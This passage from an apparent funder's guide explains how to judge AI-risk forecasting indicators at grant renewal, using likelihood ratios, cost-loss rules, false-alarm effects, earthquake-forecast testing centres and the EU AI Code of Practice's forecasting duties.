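The chance that an uninformative indicator passes is the easier part of each ratio to estimate, because a statistician can often calculate or simulate it. In the earlier example of 20 uninformative indicators, each had a 1 in 32 chance of catching all five crises. Suppose an informative indicator would do so 85% of the time. If the builder tried only one indicator, a perfect backtest has a ratio of 0.85 / 0.031, or about 27. If the builder tried 20 and reported the best, at least one uninformative indicator would score perfectly 47% of the time, so the ratio is only about 1.8. A funder who doesn't know how many versions the builder tried can't tell which ratio applies.

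The chance that an informative indicator passes is harder to estimate, because it requires a record of indicators that turned out to be good. AI risk has no such record, so this half of the ratio is mostly judgment. Emergent constraints from climate science offer a rough guide to the starting probability. Of these, 21% passed Caldwell and colleagues' review, and 38% of the significant ones survived Schlund and colleagues' retest. A starting probability of 30% lies between these figures, although climate constraints are a distant comparison. A funder who starts at 10% ends at 38% after the same three passes.

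Small errors in the ratios also compound. If all three are too high by a factor of 1.3, the 70% becomes 51%, and if all three are too low by that factor, it becomes 84%. The funder should report a range and not rely on a decision that changes within it. It also helps if the builder and a sceptic each write down the pass rates they expect before the tests run, since anyone who already knows the results can choose ratios to suit them.

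### Three levels of reliance

At the lowest level of reliance, the project keeps publishing its readings, but nobody acts on them. At the next level, a warning triggers a review, in which outside experts check the data, examine the AI systems concerned and recommend what to do. At the highest level, a warning triggers a costly commitment, such as a halt to training.

Meteorologists have a rule for deciding how much certainty an action requires. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, considers someone who can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L. If the event has probability p, acting costs C and not acting costs p × L on average, so the *cost-loss rule* is

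act if p > C / L

The ratio can be low. Richardson cites studies that put it at 0.03 for protecting drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting roads, so a road manager should send out the trucks even when the chance of ice is only 13%.

To use the rule here, the funder first needs the chance of the outcome after a warning. If the indicator has a 70% chance of being informative, this is

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 15% = 32.5%

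and at 54% it is 28.5%. The table applies the rule to two possible responses, with invented costs. The loss averted is what the response would save if the outcome were really coming, which may be much less than the total harm. The last column gives the lowest probability of being informative at which a warning would justify the response.

| Response to a warning | Cost | Loss averted | Threshold (C / L) | Informative with probability |
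|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | $10 million | $50 million | 20% | 20% |
| Six-month halt to training | $7 billion | $20 billion | 35% | 80% |

Whether the figure is 54% or 70%, the review is worth its cost and the halt is not justified, so the dispute about independence doesn't affect either decision.

Someone who thinks runaway AI progress could kill everyone will object that the loss is far greater than $20 billion. A large enough loss might lower the threshold for a halt to 5%. But the baseline chance is already 15%, so the rule would then support a halt even without a warning from the indicator. The argument for halting would depend on the baseline and the stakes, so further work on the indicator would not change it. The baseline may also be more disputed than the indicator. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Anthropic chief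 executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades with experts' estimate of a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050.

An indicator is useful only for responses whose cost-loss ratio lies between the chance of the event without a warning and the chance after one. That range was wide for the currency-crisis model that Boonman and colleagues tested. In its strictest test, 42% of the quarters it flagged came before a crisis, compared with 3.5% (12 of 341) of the quarters it did not flag. A finance ministry with a cost-loss ratio of 20% would have gained from following the model. One with a ratio of 2% would have done better to protect itself all the time, and one with a ratio of 50% would have done better to ignore the flags.

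Richardson notes that the rule requires calibrated probabilities. Forecasters can usually get these by comparing past forecasts with results and relabelling them, but they can't do that for a 40% forecast that has never resolved. The simple version of the rule also counts everything in money and treats a certain loss of $1 billion and a 10% chance of losing $10 billion as equally bad, although many governments would pay extra to avoid the larger loss.

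### What false alarms do to the response

If the outcome follows a warning 30% of the time, seven in ten reviews will be followed by no outcome, even if every review was justified. People may then stop responding to warnings. Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* applies the cost-loss rule to the fable. Six villagers who run up the hill for an hour lose $60 of work between them, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $600 in total, so the boy should shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Responding would be worthwhile even if up to 90% of his shouts were false alarms, but the villagers gave up after two or three.

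Roulston and Smith then assume that more people respond when the warning threshold is higher. In their simplest case, action costs almost nothing, forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the share of people who respond equals the threshold. The best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, instead of nearly zero. Britain's severe weather service was using 60% for its early warnings, which seems too high under the ordinary rule but might make sense if the public tolerates few false alarms.

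Raising the threshold helps much less when confident forecasts are rare, as is likely for AI risk. Roulston and Smith found savings below 5% when events were rare and users were very intolerant of false alarms, because such users respond only to near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever occur. They also acknowledged that the link between false alarms and response is poorly understood. For an AI indicator, it is probably better to keep the threshold for a review low and send the warning to a small body that has a duty to carry out the review. The project should tell that body in advance how many reviews are likely to find nothing. A public alarm could have a higher threshold.

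### What to keep paying for

We can use the same figures to estimate what the readings are worth. At 70%, a review after a warning has an expected net benefit of 0.325 × $50 million − $10 million, or $6.25 million. At 54%, it is $4.25 million. If there is an even chance of a warning in the next three years, the readings are worth about $3.1 million at 70% and $2.1 million at 54% to whoever would bear the loss. Even at the original 30%, they are worth about $600,000. If the project can keep collecting and publishing them for $100,000 a year, the funder should pay for that in all three cases.

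Whether to fund further validation research is a separate decision. The review is justified if the indicator has more than a 20% chance of being informative, and the halt only if that chance is above 80%, so research matters for these decisions only if it could move the probability across one of those thresholds. One more independent test with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the probability from 70% to 82%, enough to justify the halt. Starting from 54%, the same test would raise it only to 70%, and the response to a warning would stay the same. Research that might expose a serious fault could still be worthwhile, because a bad enough result would push the probability below 20% and make even the review a waste of money.

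A short extension can also make sense when an important question will resolve soon after the renewal decision is due. In the question ladder described earlier, the most valuable question resolved at month 36, six months after the funder had to decide. A funder in that position can pay for six more months of readings and scoring and, once it has the answer, decide whether to keep funding the research.

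### When AI moves faster than the renewal schedule

If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold over a three-year grant. The best models at month 30 would complete tasks about 23 times as long as the best models checked at month 12 could. A proxy test on the older models may be weak evidence about the newer ones, so the funder should discount it. One simple way is to take the square root of its ratio, which halves the test's weight. If the funder does this for all three tests in the example, the 70% becomes 50%.

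A warning may also appear before the renewal date, so the grant should name events that bring the decision forward, such as a reading above the threshold, a test score close to its ceiling or a new type of model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for AI developers, uses both dates and events. The developer runs quick tests each time *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better training methods) doubles, and before giving a model new tools or wider access. It also fully assesses the most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions. A funder could similarly schedule monthly readings and a yearly review, and set aside money for one urgent review that requires no application.

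Automated forecasts can keep pace with AI progress more easily than expert panels can. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has a group of leading AI models research and forecast catastrophic risks every week. It also asks them how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected, so a funder could see which forecast to use as progress speeds up. But the institute will presumably replace the models as better ones appear, and a change in the forecast could then come from the new models rather than from events in the world. Running the old and new groups side by side for some weeks, like the overlap period for a benchmark, would show how much of the change came from switching models.

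### Testing centres for earthquake forecasts

Earthquake researchers have built an organisation that keeps testing forecasts after the projects that made them end. It grew out of a working group on Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM), which began in 2001. According to *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013), the group encouraged researchers to submit competing models because it expected to learn more from a contest than from a single consensus model. In the first experiment, the models had to forecast California's earthquakes from 2006 to 2011 using only data from before 2006.

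All the teams used the same format. *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009), which describes two of the models, explains that modellers had to give the expected number of earthquakes in each 0.1 by 0.1 degree square, for each magnitude step of 0.1. The five-year forecasts covered magnitudes of 4.95 and above. A scorer can therefore decide what counts as a hit without the modeller's help.

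The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) took over and extended the work. It supplies the earthquake data, keeps the submitted models and publishes the rules for judging them, so the modellers do none of these things for themselves. *Residual analysis methods for space–time point processes* (2012) lists testing centres in Japan, Switzerland, New Zealand and the United States, and names the first two standard tests. The N-test checks the total number of earthquakes. If a model expected 20 and 31 occurred, for example, the chance of so many is about 1.4% under the usual assumption that earthquakes are independent, and the model fails at the 5% level. The L-test also checks whether they occurred where the model expected them, using

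log-likelihood = Σ (n × ln λ − λ − ln n!)

where λ is the expected number in a square and magnitude step, and n is the number that occurred.

In August 2009, CSEP started an experiment in Italy for which researchers deposited eighteen five-year and ten-year earthquake forecasts with the centre at ETH Zurich, according to *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010). The ten-year forecasts could not be fully scored before 2019, so the centre had to plan to hold them for longer than most research grants last. In the meantime, researchers scored twelve of the eighteen on past earthquakes, which also helped them study the trade-off between the length of an experiment and the robustness of its results.

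Researchers still use CSEP's tests on newer generations of models. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024) applies the procedure to neural networks, each of which simulates the next 24 hours 10,000 times at the start of every day in the test. Its baseline is ETAS, a well-known aftershock model that CSEP was already testing in 2012. The scoring methods have kept changing, and *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) proposes further additions. An AI project that copies the design should fix one main score at the start and let later researchers add others, because a score that someone invents after seeing the results is weaker evidence.

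An AI testing centre could ask for the probability that each of ten leading developers will have each of five kinds of incident in each quarter. That gives 200 forecasts a year in one format, though many would depend on one another. The main difficulty would be the data, because an AI incident may enter the record only if the company reports it, whereas seismometers record earthquakes of this size automatically.

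### Terms that let the test outlive the grant

A single project can get much of the same protection from its grant agreement. In the example below, the project issues five-year forecasts at the start of each of its three years, so the forecast windows close at months 60, 72 and 84.

| Term | Example wording |
|---|---|
| Scored milestones | By month 24, the scorer publishes Brier scores for at least 20 short-range forecasts, next to the baseline's scores |
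| Deposit | The project deposits every forecast with a public registry on the day it issues it, together with the data and scoring code |
| Independent scorer | A named organisation with no stake in the indicator applies the resolution rules and publishes the result |
| Scoring appointments | The scorer reports at months 60, 72 and 84, for fees that the funder pays into a separate account at the start |
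| Second custodian | An institution with a different funder keeps a full copy and reruns the code once a year |
| Unbroken series | The project spends $100,000 a year on readings and overlap periods, and may not use this money for anything else |

The funder should make the milestone payment when the project publishes its score, whether the score is good or bad. If the money depended on a good score, the project would choose easy questions. The funder should consider the score when deciding on renewal, as part of the evidence on nested checks. Requiring new findings as a milestone is even worse for a long series, as the Keeling curve's managers found when a funder wanted two discoveries a year.

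Setting scoring dates in advance matters because scoring otherwise depends on someone remembering to do it. Tetlock's forecasts from 1988 got their final scores after 2022, under new funders, but Tetlock was still there to do the work. When the conflict-warning system FAST closed, it left few if any dated probabilities that anyone could score later. Paying the scorer in advance also lets a project's critics get the result even if its staff have lost interest.

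The second custodian costs little and makes the record more likely to survive. If an institution has a 5% chance each year of closing or losing the record, it has about a 60% chance of still holding it after ten years. With two such institutions, the chance that at least one still has it is 84%, provided that their risks are independent. Each custodian's job includes rerunning the code every year, because a program stored safely for a decade may not run on current computers.

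### A forecasting duty that does not depend on grants

European regulation has produced another kind of long-range forecast. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

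That chapter, reproduced in full in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires each signatory to divide risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. For each risk, the signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It must also make its best efforts to collect information for these estimates after a model goes on sale. It reviews its whole safety framework at least every 12 months and gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of each update.

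The code also distinguishes levels of reliance. Quick tests at set points can lead to a full assessment, and a company must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the legal obligations behind it either way. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A company that does not sign must show compliance another way, which might not include a forecast.

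These forecasts have limits as risk indicators. They cover what a company's own models can do, not whether harm follows. The company also influences the result, since it defines the tiers and can delay a model. The measure that calls for the estimates includes no requirement to score them later. This omission is strange because another measure calls for safety margins that allow for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", and a company that never scores its estimates will not know how accurate they were.

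Forecasts would be easy to score if companies used a standard form. METR's template has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the time until a model exceeds the current tier. If a company's forecasts are calibrated, about half of these events should happen before the 50th percentile and about 80% between the 10th and the 90th. The chapter's lead drafters expected it to apply to between 5 and 15 companies. Every signatory must assess the same four risks, so there would be 20 to 60 estimates a year. That is enough to reveal large errors within a few years, although one surprising year for AI would affect all the estimates.

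The code's signatory taskforce has considered combining the companies' estimates into a joint forecast for the whole industry, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), which covers the next meeting, in July, mentions no further step. A joint forecast would be useful for planning, but the AI Office should also keep the separate estimates, because an average hides which companies forecast well. The drafters had also urged the AI Office to set up a foresight unit, since nobody there was responsible for following the frontier of AI. Such a unit could score the companies' forecasts.

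### Common errors at renewal

A reviewer can find most of these errors in the renewal file, without knowing much about AI.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Counting the same evidence twice | The backtest and the nested checks use the same benchmark, or most of the passes come from one fast year |
| Treating open forecasts as closed | The application gives a false positive rate although no window has ended |
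| Leaving out failures | Every test in the file is a pass, and nobody states how many versions or questions the project dropped |
| Taking consistency for accuracy | The forecasts fit together and respond sensibly to news, but no score appears next to a baseline |
| Changing the indicator and keeping its record | The current threshold is newer than the results that support it |
| Using one level of trust for every purpose | The same reading triggers a review and a halt, and nobody has estimated the cost of either |
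| Relying on old models | The proxy test predates the latest type of model, and its ratio has not changed since |
| Paying for novelty | The milestones list papers and new features, while the monthly readings have no budget of their own |
| Leaving the final score to chance | No named person has a date, a fee and a copy of the code for scoring the forecasts after the grant ends |
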